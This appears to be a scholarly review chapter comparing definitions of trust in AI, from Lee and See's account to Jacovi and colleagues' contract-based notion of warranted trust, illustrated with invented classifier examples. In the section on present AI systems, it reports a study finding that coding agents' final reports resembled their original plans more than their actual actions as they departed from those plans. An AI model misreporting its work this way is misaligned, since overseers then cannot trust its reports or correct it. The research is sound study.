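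Being able to predict someone is therefore not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees can predict the punishment, but they are no more willing to risk delivering the news. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish being willing to take a risk from taking it. In their model, a person takes the risk only if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation.

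They limit the definition to parties whom the truster perceives as acting by choice. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. It isn't clear that anyone could trust an X-ray classifier in this sense, although someone who thinks a chatbot has intentions could perhaps trust it. Lee and See avoid the difficulty by allowing the agent to be a machine, which fits ordinary usage. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

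Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, try to combine the two definitions. They rename Lee and See's attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keep the word "trust" for the intention. In their model, a person compares how things would probably go with and without the AI's help, then decides whether to trust it. They call the person's view of how things would go without the AI "perceived risk", even though it includes possible gains. The model explains why a driver may praise her navigation system and still take her usual road in rush hour, because she may expect that road to be even better.

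The two definitions are less compatible than this suggests. Mayer and colleagues treat trust as a matter of degree and compare it with perceived risk to predict behaviour. Wisniewski and colleagues make the comparison one step earlier, so trust is its result, and a person either trusts or does not.

Wisniewski and colleagues also object to judging whether trust is appropriate only by comparing it with what the machine can do. Suppose the navigation system gets drivers to work on time on 60% of days and the usual road does so on 80%. A driver who estimates 60% for the system and 50% for the road will mistakenly follow the system, even though she judged it accurately. Wisniewski and colleagues would call her trust inappropriate, while Lee and See would probably say that her trust was appropriate but her confidence in her own route was too low. Either way, a better explanation of the system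 would not have helped her, because her mistake was about the road.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They describe three ways in which trust can match what a system can do. To illustrate these with numbers, suppose the doctor's trust is the percentage of cases in which she expects the classifier to be right. Strictly speaking, this is a belief, but it is used here because an attitude has no natural unit.

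*Calibration* is the match between the level of trust and the system's capability, which is different from the calibration of a model's probabilities. If the classifier is right in 80% of cases, a doctor whose trust is 95 trusts it 15 points too much, and one whose trust is 60 trusts it 20 points too little.

*Resolution* is how far trust changes when capability changes. In this invented example, the classifier does better on clearer images:

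| Quality of the X-ray | Cases the classifier gets right | Doctor's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 73 |
| Average | 75% | 75 |
| Good | 90% | 77 |

If the three kinds of image are equally common, her trust is perfectly calibrated on average. But the classifier's capability varies by 30 points and her trust by only 4, so she trusts it 13 points too much on poor images and 13 too little on good ones.

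*Specificity* concerns what trust is attached to. Suppose the classifier is right about pneumonia in 90% of cases and about broken ribs in 60%. A doctor who gives it a 75 for both has low *functional* specificity, because she trusts the classifier as a whole rather than its separate functions. *Temporal* specificity is how closely trust follows changes over time. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the classifier's accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, a doctor with low temporal specificity will keep trusting it at close to 90.

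Lee and Neville Moray found that operators' trust lags behind such changes in a way that a first-order differential equation can describe. A simple equation of this kind is

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{C - T}{\tau},$$

where $T$ is trust, $C$ is capability and $\tau$ is a time constant. If $\tau$ is one week, the doctor's trust will be about 77 a week after the new scanner arrives and 73 after two weeks, and until it reaches 70 she will trust the classifier too much. Lee and Moray's own equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variation in operators' reliance.

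These distinctions suggest that explanations can help users judge individual cases, which an overall accuracy figure cannot do. Learning that the classifier is right 75% of the time may correct the doctor's calibration, but she still won't know which cases to doubt. An attribution that highlights the lung in one X-ray and a watermark in another might help her identify the doubtful cases, provided that it is faithful and she knows what the watermark means.

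### What trust is based on

Lee and See sort the information that trust is based on into three kinds. They match these with the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues think make a person trustworthy: ability, integrity (keeping to principles that the truster accepts) and benevolence (wanting to do the truster good).

| Kind of information | What it describes | Example for a pneumonia classifier | Counterpart in people |
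|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the system does | It was right in 90% of cases at this hospital last year | Ability |
| Process | How it works | It uses the lower part of the lungs | Integrity |
| Purpose | Why its designers built it | They built it to screen adults in emergency departments | Benevolence |

A machine has no intentions, so purpose refers to what its designers intended and whether people are using the machine in that way.

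People often have one kind of information before the others. In an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Moray, operators who had read about an automated system's purpose began with high trust on that basis. People can also infer one kind from another, for instance by taking a good record as a sign of a sound method. Lee and See report that trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) therefore recommends that robots' explanations cover all three kinds, including what the robot can and cannot do by design and how confident it is.

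People can process this information *analytically*, by reasoning about it, as when the doctor weighs the classifier's error rate against the consequences of a missed case. They can also process it *analogically*, by judging from category or reputation, as when she trusts the classifier because a regulator approved it or a colleague recommended it. Even rumours can affect trust. In one experiment, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how common false alarms were counteracted this.

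The *affective* way is through feeling. Lee and See quote a worker who had judged a boiler by its sounds, smells and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable without these cues in a computerized control room. They think trust is ultimately an emotional response, and that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse. If so, the look of a display can affect trust regardless of the information it contains. In one study, pilots were more inclined to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A heat map on an X-ray might have a similar effect, even on a doctor who learns nothing from it.

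### Comparison with the feature-based definition

The feature-based definition describes a system, so someone can apply Ribeiro and colleagues' removal test to a classifier that nobody has used. The result depends only on the classifier, the input and the list of unreasonable features. Lee and See's definition applies only once somebody depends on the classifier for something, because it describes that person's attitude.

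In Lee and See's terms, a list of features is process information. They would ask whether the process suits the user's goal, which the removal test ignores. The goal matters for the pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. An insurer could reasonably trust it to forecast deaths, but a doctor could not trust it for deciding whom to send home. Lee and See's account can describe this difference without calling the model trustworthy or untrustworthy. It can also allow for what is at stake. Under the feature-based definition, a film recommender and a bail model that use equally silly features are equally untrustworthy, even though hardly anyone is vulnerable to a bad film recommendation.

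Lee and See also allow trust to rest on performance alone. A doctor who has checked 500 of the classifier's readings against the final diagnoses may trust it appropriately without seeing any of the features it uses. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what lay users want from explanations, most participants said they needed to know a model's accuracy before they could trust it. Important features were the next most common request. *EUCA* suggests that people use accuracy as a substitute because they cannot judge how the model reaches its decisions.

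Experts may also have trouble judging the process. In *Whether to trust*, Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024) apply the three kinds of information to machine learning. They argue that a model which outperforms experts must have found relationships the experts don't know, so its reasoning will never fully match theirs. An expert who trusts only familiar reasoning would then reject the model where it could help her most. "Never" seems too strong, because a model could also outperform people by weighing familiar features more consistently. But anyone who judges trustworthiness only by familiar features does risk rejecting a useful model.

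The feature-based definition also assumes that people judge analytically, by comparing the features with what they know. But a doctor might trust the model more because the explanation looks professional. The feature-based definition has no term for this, while Lee and See would call it an affective influence and check whether her trust still matched the model's capability.

A system with a known fault can still be worth using. Lee and See report that operators can come to trust automation with a systematic fault once they learn to work around it, and that a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one. A doctor who learns that her classifier responds to a watermark could keep using it on images without one, if it performs well on them.

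Lee and See do not, however, say what makes a machine-learning model trustworthy. They call automation trustworthy if it "performs efficiently and reliably", and their diagram of calibration treats capability and trustworthiness as the same thing. A researcher must therefore know a system's capability to tell whether trust in it is calibrated. Engineers can often measure a pump controller's capability by running the pump. But Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did worse in Indiana than on held-out images, so developers who had tested it only on those images would have encouraged doctors in Indiana to trust it too much. Inspecting the features a network uses can raise suspicion of such a problem before anyone has labelled cases from the new hospital, and Lee and See's account offers no other way to do this.

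*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) fills part of the gap by turning the three kinds of information into properties of an AI model. The model's ability includes its robustness to changed data. Its "process integrity", or how well its way of deciding suits the user's goal, is a separate basis for trust and concerns its disposition more than its results. The use of sensible features then becomes one component of trustworthiness among several.

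The two accounts can lead to opposite descriptions of the same decision. Lee and See distinguish *trustworthy* automation, which performs well, from *trustable* automation, which people can understand well enough to trust appropriately. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system is sometimes the better choice, because the most capable algorithms may be the hardest to understand. The Pittsburgh researchers did this when they chose logistic regression over a more accurate neural network for pneumonia patients. In Lee and See's terms, they gave up some trustworthiness for a more trustable model, whereas a defender of the feature-based definition would say they chose the model whose trustworthiness they could check.

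### Whether it fits present AI systems

Much of the research that Lee and See reviewed concerns autopilots, process plants and vehicle navigation aids. One objection is that AI agents now act for people, whereas most research on trust has studied systems that recommend or inform. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent sends an email, the user has to judge whether it should have sent one, as well as whether the email is correct. This is a fair criticism of many recent experiments but less so of Lee and See, since autopilots and pump controllers also act. However, an autopilot has a narrow range of actions that its designers chose, so knowing the designers' purpose probably tells a user more about an autopilot than about an agent that can do almost anything on a computer.

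Another difficulty is that Lee and See assume a designer decides what the display shows, but AI agents write their own reports. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real sessions. A report referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the report could recover about a fifth of the log. A good summary leaves out routine steps, so these figures alone don't show that the reports were bad. But the figures were no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a report's coverage doesn't warn the developer of problems. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

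Some researchers think that the account neglects the social side of trust. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, surveyed almost 3,000 people in China and the United States and found four components of trust in generative AI: feeling, competence, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. They cite Lee and See for a purely rational kind of trust, which is unfair because Lee and See call trust an affective response. Everett and colleagues make a better case, suggesting that a focus on performance suited early systems with limited functions. They cite a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in algorithms and automated vehicles better than trust in chatbots and social robots. They add that people distrust autonomous weapons largely on moral grounds. Lee and See's definition doesn't account well for this moral distrust, because someone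 may distrust a weapon precisely because they are sure it would achieve its user's goals.

John Lee has since revised the account. In *Trusting Automation* (2021), he and Chiou argue that research on calibrating trust has neglected how people and capable machines affect each other. They want designers to support trusting as a continuing process by building machines that respond to people and can resolve conflicts between goals. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee add that older studies mostly assume a person supervising a highly capable machine. They argue that people doing complex work face hard decisions even when they have the relevant information, and that more information can overwhelm them. They propose five criteria for a machine's responsiveness but have not yet turned them into a tested measure.

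Lee and See say that trust guides reliance when a complete understanding of the machine is impractical. This is true of almost any large neural network, so in this respect their account may fit present AI better than it fitted autopilots. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) supports the idea that trust can stand in for understanding with a formal model in which explaining something means finding a path to it from knowledge that both parties share. The search can fail even when both are honest and rational, and people may then have to trust instead of understanding. Explainable AI researchers usually assume that understanding comes before trust.

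Lee and See's definition therefore still works fairly well, though it doesn't cover moral objections. Their advice to give people information about a system's performance, process and purpose is harder to follow when the system has no single purpose and writes its own reports.

### The newsgroups classifier

Lee and See's definition can be applied to the newsgroups classifier only once someone has a goal for it. Suppose a moderator wants to sort posts from the two newsgroups and expects the classifier to be right 94% of the time. Her trust is well calibrated, even though the classifier relies on words such as "Posting". A teacher who expects the same accuracy on web pages about religion trusts the classifier too much, because it gets only 57.3% of them right, about 37 points below what she expects.

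LIME's explanations could help the teacher, who would see that the classifier depends on email header words that her web pages do not contain. They could harm the moderator if she decided that a classifier that relies on such words must be useless and went back to sorting posts by hand. If she kept using it, the explanations would give her a reason to recheck its accuracy when Keith stops posting.

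## Trust as the belief that a stated commitment will be kept

The moderator and the teacher use the newsgroups classifier for different jobs, and it does only the moderator's job well, so a single verdict on whether it deserves trust would mislead one of them. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by asking what a person trusts a model to do. They wrote *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* to supply the definition of trust that explainable AI research usually lacks.

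Jacovi and colleagues use the word "contract" for whatever a person trusts a model to do. A contract can be explicit or implied, and it can concern accuracy, fairness, privacy or any other useful behaviour. A medical classifier that is too inaccurate to diagnose anyone could still keep a contract to point researchers towards links worth studying. The idea comes from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant, who analysed trust between people in terms of commitments. Jacovi and colleagues like the word partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation.

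### A model that is right half the time

Jacovi and colleagues' main example is a model that is right in 50% of cases on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than tossing a coin. Its errors could follow a pattern that an explanation can reveal, even though it seems obvious that nobody should trust the model to be correct. For instance, Jacovi and colleagues suggest a credit-scoring model that does better for some groups of applicants than for others. The figures here are invented, and half the applicants are in each of two groups.

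| Applicants | A model that guesses | A model with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 50% right | 90% right |
| Short credit history | 50% right | 10% right |
| Everyone | 50% right | 50% right |

A loan officer who knows the pattern can follow the second model for applicants with long histories and ignore it for the others. If she reverses its answers for the others instead, she will be right in 90% of all cases. The explanation has given her a reason to trust some of the predictions, although it has not changed any of them.

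Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than trusting its general performance. This describes well what an explanation can add, but it seems too strong as a definition, because a person can reasonably trust a model that is right in 99 cases out of 100 without knowing which case it will get wrong. The loan officer also can't find the pattern from a list of features alone, because someone has to check the model's answers against what the applicants later did.

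### Definitions of trust and distrust

The formal definitions concern a person $H$, a model $M$ and a contract $C$:

- $M$ is *trustworthy to* $C$ if it is capable of maintaining $C$.
- $H$ *trusts* $M$ to $C$ if $H$ perceives $M$ as trustworthy to $C$ and accepts vulnerability to what $M$ does.
- $H$ *distrusts* $M$ to $C$ if $H$ perceives $M$ as not trustworthy to $C$ and for that reason does not accept vulnerability.
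- $H$'s trust is *warranted* if $M$'s trustworthiness causes it, so that changing $M$'s ability to maintain $C$ could in theory change $H$'s trust.

Trust here combines a belief about the model with something close to the willingness to be vulnerable that Mayer and colleagues describe. Distrust is more than a lack of trust, since a doctor who has never heard of a classifier neither trusts nor distrusts it.

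Some common situations fall between the two definitions. The graduate students who thought AI less dependable than their teaching assistants still accepted some vulnerability by asking it for help. A loan applicant may think her bank's model is unfair but have no other bank to go to. Jacovi and colleagues apply their definition only to applicants who can choose whether to use the model.

Contracts also include the context of use. "Detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai" and "detect pneumonia in X-rays from Indiana" are different contracts, and the network that Zech and colleagues trained met the first better than the second. Robert Hoffman, who studies how people work with machines, has argued that trust is too varied to measure on one scale. For example, he trusts his word processor with simple documents but expects it to crash on long ones. Jacovi and colleagues reply that these are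 separate contracts, each with its own level of trust.

### Warranted trust

Suppose two doctors trust the same pneumonia classifier. The first trusts it because she has seen it do well on labelled X-rays from her own hospital, and the second because he likes its polished display. If an update made the classifier worse, repeating the test would lower the first doctor's trust. The second doctor would keep trusting it because the display would look the same. Only the first doctor's trust is warranted, because it depends on how well the classifier works.

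A good display can still be a sign of a good model. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the two will often occur together because a project with a large budget can afford both. But the display doesn't improve the predictions. They cite a study by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

Unwarranted trust may never cause harm. If the classifier stays accurate, the doctor who trusts it because she likes its display will still get good results, but only by luck.

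Jacovi and colleagues say that warranted trust is sometimes called calibrated trust, but trust can be one without being the other. Suppose a doctor expects a classifier to be right 80% of the time because she likes its colours. If it happens to be right that often, her trust is well calibrated but unwarranted. Another doctor's trust might rise and fall with the classifier's accuracy but always be 15 points too high, which would make it warranted but badly calibrated. Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no single definition of appropriate trust and treat warranted trust as one of several related concepts.

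Because of the words "in theory", the definition of warranted trust, read literally, would count almost all trust as warranted. Even the doctor who likes the display would lose trust if the classifier began to find pneumonia in every patient. It is more useful to ask how much a person's trust changes when the model's quality changes, and Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to measure this.

### Trust from reasoning and trust from results

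Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its results. Jacovi and colleagues call trust based on reasoning *intrinsic*. A person gains it if she understands how the model reaches its decisions and that process matches her prior views about how it should work. They compare it to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behavior, and is like trusting a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses.

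The feature-based definition describes one case of intrinsic trust, in which people's prior views are about features and the contract is usually accuracy. People can also have prior views about other parts of a model's reasoning, such as the order of its steps or the sources it consults. They don't always need to understand the details of that reasoning. For example, a patient can see that the studies a doctor cites are respectable and support the doctor's claims without being able to follow the studies.

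This account improves on the feature-based definition in two ways. First, intrinsic trust requires the person to understand the model's true reasoning, so the law students who were willing to deploy a bail model after reading a misleading explanation did not have intrinsic trust in it. Second, a prior view matters only if it helps to uphold the contract. A doctor's view that asthma is dangerous matters to a contract about which pneumonia patients to send home, but not to an insurer's contract to forecast deaths.

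Jacovi and colleagues also write that a model is "more trustworthy" when its reasoning matches the user's prior views. This does not fit their own definition, because whether a model can maintain a contract doesn't depend on what the user believes. If two doctors disagree about asthma, a model cannot be trustworthy to the same contract for one of them and not for the other. It makes more sense to treat the match as evidence that the model is trustworthy.

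Someone with no prior views about a task, such as a patient who has never heard of BUN, cannot gain intrinsic trust, however simple the model is. She would need extrinsic trust, which Jacovi and colleagues trace to three sources: an expert's opinion, the model's results in actual use, and test sets with known answers. Results from actual use are realistic, but the right answers may be missing and nobody controls which cases come up. Developers can design a test set for a particular contract, for instance by comparing a model's performance on large groups of people of different races.

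Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation. The examples must have correct labels and represent the cases that the contract covers, and conditions must not change much afterwards. For example, the held-out images that Zech and colleagues used did not represent the cases in a contract that covers Indiana. The measure must also match the contract, which can be difficult. Fairness has several mathematical definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so a model that passes a test based on one may still violate a contract that requires fairness.

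On this account, an explanation can be useful by raising trust in a model that keeps its contract or distrust in one that doesn't. Jacovi and colleagues add that explanations can make a model itself more trustworthy, as with the credit-scoring model. That is true only if the contract includes showing the loan officer which answers to believe. If the contract is to be right in most cases, the model breaks it with or without the explanation.

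### The three-step test

Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing how far people's trust is warranted by measuring it, changing the model's real trustworthiness, and measuring trust again. Researchers could handicap the model, improve its predictions, or replace it with one that is always right. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

Suppose that researchers ask doctors to rate their trust in a pneumonia classifier from 0 to 100. Some doctors see its recent results on their hospital's X-rays, and others see a polished display with no results. After the first rating, the researchers secretly reduce the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 60% for half of each group.

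| What the doctors see | What happens to the classifier | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent results | Gets worse | 75 | 50 |
| Recent results | Stays the same | 75 | 70 |
| Polished display | Gets worse | 85 | 82 |
| Polished display | Stays the same | 85 | 82 |

Doctors who saw results lowered their rating by 25 points when the classifier got worse and by 5 when it stayed the same, so the change in the classifier accounts for about 20 points. For doctors who saw the polished display, the change in the classifier accounts for none. A researcher who took only the first rating would have concluded that the polished display produced more trust. The rows in which the classifier stays the same are added here to the published test. Without them, the researcher could not tell whether doctors changed their ratings in response to the classifier or because of boredom or second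 thoughts.

Doctors also need to see enough cases to notice the change. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and a doctor sees only five more cases, the classifier has about a one in three chance of getting all five right. Her rating might then stay the same even if she paid close attention to the results.

The researchers must also vary the quality the contract covers. If they replace the classifier with one that is equally accurate at this hospital but uses stranger features, doctors who see feature attributions may trust it less. If the contract covers only accuracy at this hospital, their trust has fallen although the model is just as trustworthy, which counts against the attributions. If the contract also covers other hospitals, the drop in trust may be justified.

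Few of the experiments described so far apply this test. In the husky experiment, the classifier never changed, so the results could not show whether the students' trust was warranted. Adebayo and colleagues came closer, because their participants rated both faulty and normal classifiers. Jacovi and colleagues say that methods for evaluating warranted trust are underdeveloped.

### Studies with nothing at stake

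Under these definitions, a person can trust a model only if she perceives a risk, meaning she thinks that some outcome would be bad for her and that it could happen. For a loan officer, the outcome might be that an applicant with a good credit score fails to repay. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

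They illustrate the problem with ERASER, a benchmark for testing the interpretability of language models. They judge each of its seven datasets by how much effort the task takes and how serious a mistake would be. They measure effort by the average length of the text in tokens (words or parts of words) and set a threshold at around 774, or a few minutes' reading. One dataset, with an average of 16 tokens, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. People can easily do this themselves, and a wrong answer harms nobody.

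Jacovi and colleagues found that only two or three of the tasks were demanding and serious enough for a study of trust. The clearest example is evidence inference, which involves reading a medical trial report to work out whether a treatment increased, decreased or did not affect an outcome. These reports average 4,761 tokens, and a mistake about a treatment could have serious consequences.

The count of two or three depends on their judgement of where to draw the lines. They accept that whether a task calls for trust depends on how someone will use the model, since even an easy task may call for it if the stakes are high. Their main point holds for any experiment in which participants lose nothing by being wrong.

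People can, however, assess a model's trustworthiness without taking any risk, just as a teacher can mark a student's work without depending on it. The crowd workers who chose between the two newsgroups classifiers did not need either one for anything, so the experiment measured their judgement of trustworthiness more than their trust.

Because this definition requires perceived risk, it implies that a doctor who thinks her classifier can never be wrong does not trust it. Yet she is the person most likely to accept its errors, and most researchers would say she trusts it far too much.

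### Policy documents as sources of contracts

Jacovi and colleagues suggest taking contracts from official guidelines. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Union published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which the European Commission summarizes on its page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Each requirement can supply several contracts. The table gives one invented contract for each requirement and shows whether a list of the features a pneumonia classifier uses would help anyone check that the contract is kept.

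| Requirement | Possible contract | Would a list of features help? |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A doctor can overrule any result before it affects treatment | A little, in deciding when to overrule |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy stays above 85% when the hospital changes its scanner | It might give a warning |
| Privacy and data governance | Nobody can extract a patient's details from the model | No |
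| Transparency | Doctors receive an explanation that they can follow | Yes |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The classifier misses pneumonia equally rarely in men and women | It might give a warning |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system stays within a limit on its electricity use | No |
| Accountability | Patients whom an error harms can get redress | No |

A classifier that uses only features a radiologist would approve of can therefore still fail most of the requirements on the list. It might miss pneumonia more often in women because the training data included few women, even though it bases its predictions on the right part of the lungs in every patient. Jacovi and colleagues matched the European requirements with types of explanation, but they suggested none for some requirements, including redress and fallback plans.

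Some of these contracts also fit poorly with the definition of trustworthiness as something a model is capable of. For example, only the hospital or the developer can give a patient redress, so an organization rather than the neural network has to keep that contract.

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness more generally as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the bodies' joint committee on information technology, a working group arrived at this definition by looking for common elements in the contributions it received. The vocabulary lists characteristics such as accuracy, privacy, safety and transparency, and notes that different ones apply in different contexts.

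The ISO/IEC definition resembles a contract but differs in two ways. First, it requires that someone can verify that the system meets expectations. For Jacovi and colleagues, a classifier that would do well at a new hospital is already trustworthy to a contract that it will do so. Second, the ISO/IEC definition depends on people's expectations, which can be unreasonable. If patients expect a classifier never to miss a case, no classifier can be trustworthy to them, while a developer could meet very low expectations with a poor one. A written contract at least specifies what the developer has promised.

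Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) explain in *Update Opacity* that the EU's AI Act turned the European requirements into binding obligations for high-risk systems. They argue that together these obligations amount to a standard of "correct functioning", which regulators use in place of trustworthiness. A system can still meet that standard after an update but behave differently, for example by becoming less accurate for one group of patients. A doctor who learned when to trust the old version may not know that anything has changed. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the old version's trustworthiness caused her trust, and she needs new evidence about the new version.

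Other critics object that the policy documents leave trust undefined. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, complains that the AI Act refers to trustworthy AI without any systematic account of trust, though Wood cites the European Parliament's 2023 text, not the final Act. The expert group took its definition from one earlier work and did not develop it. It defines trust as a set of beliefs about someone's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on them in a risky situation, or both. A researcher could therefore measure either a belief or an intention and claim to be following the definition.

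Wood prefers to separate *performance trust*, about whether a system is capable and reliable, from *moral trust*, about whether it is sincere and ethical. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman found this division in how people use words related to trust. Wood gives the example of a weapon that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but does not account for nearby civilians. Soldiers in a conventional war might call it trustworthy, but peacekeepers would not. Wood comments that the difference may lie in "the mission, not the drone", which is also a good reason to state the contract.

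Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, doubt that a better definition would end the disagreement. They held a discussion among the heads of interdisciplinary institutes at George Washington University and identified four worldviews, which treat trust as a matter of measurement, social relationships, power, or everyday checking. The list may be incomplete, since it comes from one university. But if Broniatowski and colleagues are right, people could agree on every contract for a classifier and still disagree about trust, because someone concerned with power will want to know who wrote the contracts.

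A regulator could reasonably answer that the law has to govern systems, not attitudes. The AI Act can require accuracy and human oversight without defining what it means for a doctor to trust a system. The lack of a definition matters more when officials claim that meeting the requirements will make people trust AI, because that claim is about people's attitudes.

### Whether people can trust a tool

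Many philosophers think that a classifier is the wrong kind of thing to trust. In 1986, Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from relying on objects. Someone who relies on a stool may be hurt or annoyed if it collapses, but the stool has not betrayed her. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the debate that has followed and agree that it would be inappropriate to expect loyalty from a lamp or an apology from a car.

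On this view, trust is reliance plus some extra factor. Philosophers disagree about whether that factor is the other party's goodwill towards the person who trusts them or an obligation the other party is under. Joshua Hatherley describes this as the difference between predicting that someone will do something and judging that they ought to. A neural network seems to have neither goodwill nor obligations, so Mark Ryan recommends replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, notes that several AI ethicists reject the phrase "trustworthy AI", drawing on decades of philosophical work on trust. Joanna Bryson worries, more practically, that companies will use talk of trustworthy machines to avoid responsibility for what their products do.

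Jacovi and colleagues take the idea of a contract from Hawley, who thought that the extra factor was a commitment by the trusted party. The objection is awkward for them because a pneumonia classifier has not made any commitment.

Jacovi and colleagues reply that people attribute intentions to AI systems, even though these are tools, and so can feel betrayed when one fails. They therefore define AI as automation to which the user attributes intent, and they call dependence on any other machine "reliance". Whether a classifier counts as AI then depends on who is using it. A radiologist who thinks of it as software can only rely on it, while a patient who thinks it is trying to help her can trust it.

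This reply shows that people feel something like trust in a classifier, but not that a classifier is a suitable thing to trust. A driver may be truly angry at her car for not starting on a cold morning, but the car owed her nothing. Jacovi and colleagues accept that AI has no real intent, so the belief that separates trust from reliance in their account is always false.

Most of their theory still holds despite this, because warrant does not depend on intent. A doctor who wrongly believes that a classifier cares about her patients may still adjust her trust whenever its results change. If researchers replaced "trust" with "reliance" throughout, the contracts and the three-step test would work much as before. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, does something similar, keeping the word "trust" and the contracts but treating AI as a tool with no moral agency.

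The word "reliance" leaves out blame, and several philosophers have tried to work out who should bear it. Margit Sutrop argues that when people speak of trusting AI, they mean trusting those who develop and use it. Durán and Pozzi object that developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do. Philip Nickel thinks that a doctor can reasonably expect an AI system to work as it should, but that its designers bear the obligation. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues leave obligations out and say that a doctor trusts a system once she relies on it without checking it. Durán and Pozzi ask why giving up the checks should turn reliance into trust.

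The developer still seems the most natural party to a contract. If a company tells a hospital in Indiana that its network will do as well there as it did in testing, the company has made a commitment that it can keep only if the network is capable enough. The doctors can rely on the network, trust the company, and blame the company if the network misses cases. Jacovi and colleagues set aside trust in developers because they class it as trust between people. This is a serious omission, because anyone who cannot test a model has to depend on what its developer says about it.

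### Whether trust requires interpretability

Shen argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. To judge a model, a person estimates the probability

$$P(\text{the model keeps contract } C \mid B),$$

where $B$ is all her evidence about how the model behaves. Shen calls each piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a "behavior certificate". Accuracy on a test set can supply one. So can an explanation: if a model uses spoons to recognize chocolate sauce, it will probably make mistakes on pictures that contain a spoon and no sauce.

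Shen considers interpretability unnecessary because anyone who can run a model as often as they like can test whether it keeps the contract. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients who receive a pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually learn to trust the device.

Interpretability usually isn't sufficient either. Programmers can read every line of a complex program and still need to run it to find out whether it works. Doctors want clinical trials of a new drug even when there are good theoretical reasons to expect it to work. Shen allows that understanding the internals of a very simple model may be enough.

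The argument that interpretability isn't necessary is correct in principle but doesn't account for the data that testing requires. To find out how well the pneumonia network worked in Indiana, Zech and colleagues needed labelled X-rays from there as well as the network itself. Shen acknowledges that people often lack such data and must infer how a model will behave. Interpretability can then reduce how much data they need, and it can also help when the contract is vague. Shen wants people to express even ethical requirements as something a computer can calculate, but concedes that this is difficult, so some contracts may stay vague.

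Running a model and explaining it also overlap. LIME produces its explanations by running the model on altered inputs, so anyone with the access that Shen considers sufficient can generate them.

Jacovi and colleagues could accept most of this, since extrinsic trust does not require explanations of the model. They claim only that explanations seem uniquely suited to producing intrinsic trust in ordinary users. They and Shen disagree mainly about how much intrinsic trust is worth when a good test is available, and Shen has the stronger case on that question.

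### The newsgroups classifier under different contracts

The newsgroups classifier is trustworthy with respect to a contract to sort posts from its two newsgroups with about 94% accuracy. The moderator's trust is warranted if it is based on the held-out test, because she would see a lower accuracy if the classifier got worse at her task. The classifier is not trustworthy with respect to the teacher's contract to sort web pages about religion equally well. If the teacher trusts it because of the same 94% figure, her trust is unwarranted.

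Replacing the original classifier with the cleaned one works as a three-step test. The cleaned classifier is more accurate than the original on web pages but less accurate on held-out posts. A teacher who looked only at the held-out figure would trust the classifier less even though it had become better at her task. Her trust would change when its trustworthiness changed, but in the wrong direction, so the definition of warranted trust should also require that both change in the same direction.

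Explanations would help the teacher here, since most of the crowd workers who saw them preferred the cleaned classifier. The moderator would do worse if she followed their preference, because the original classifier is more accurate on her posts. She would have to give up the original only if her contract also prohibited the classifier from using words from email headers.

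## How the choice of measure decides what "trust" means

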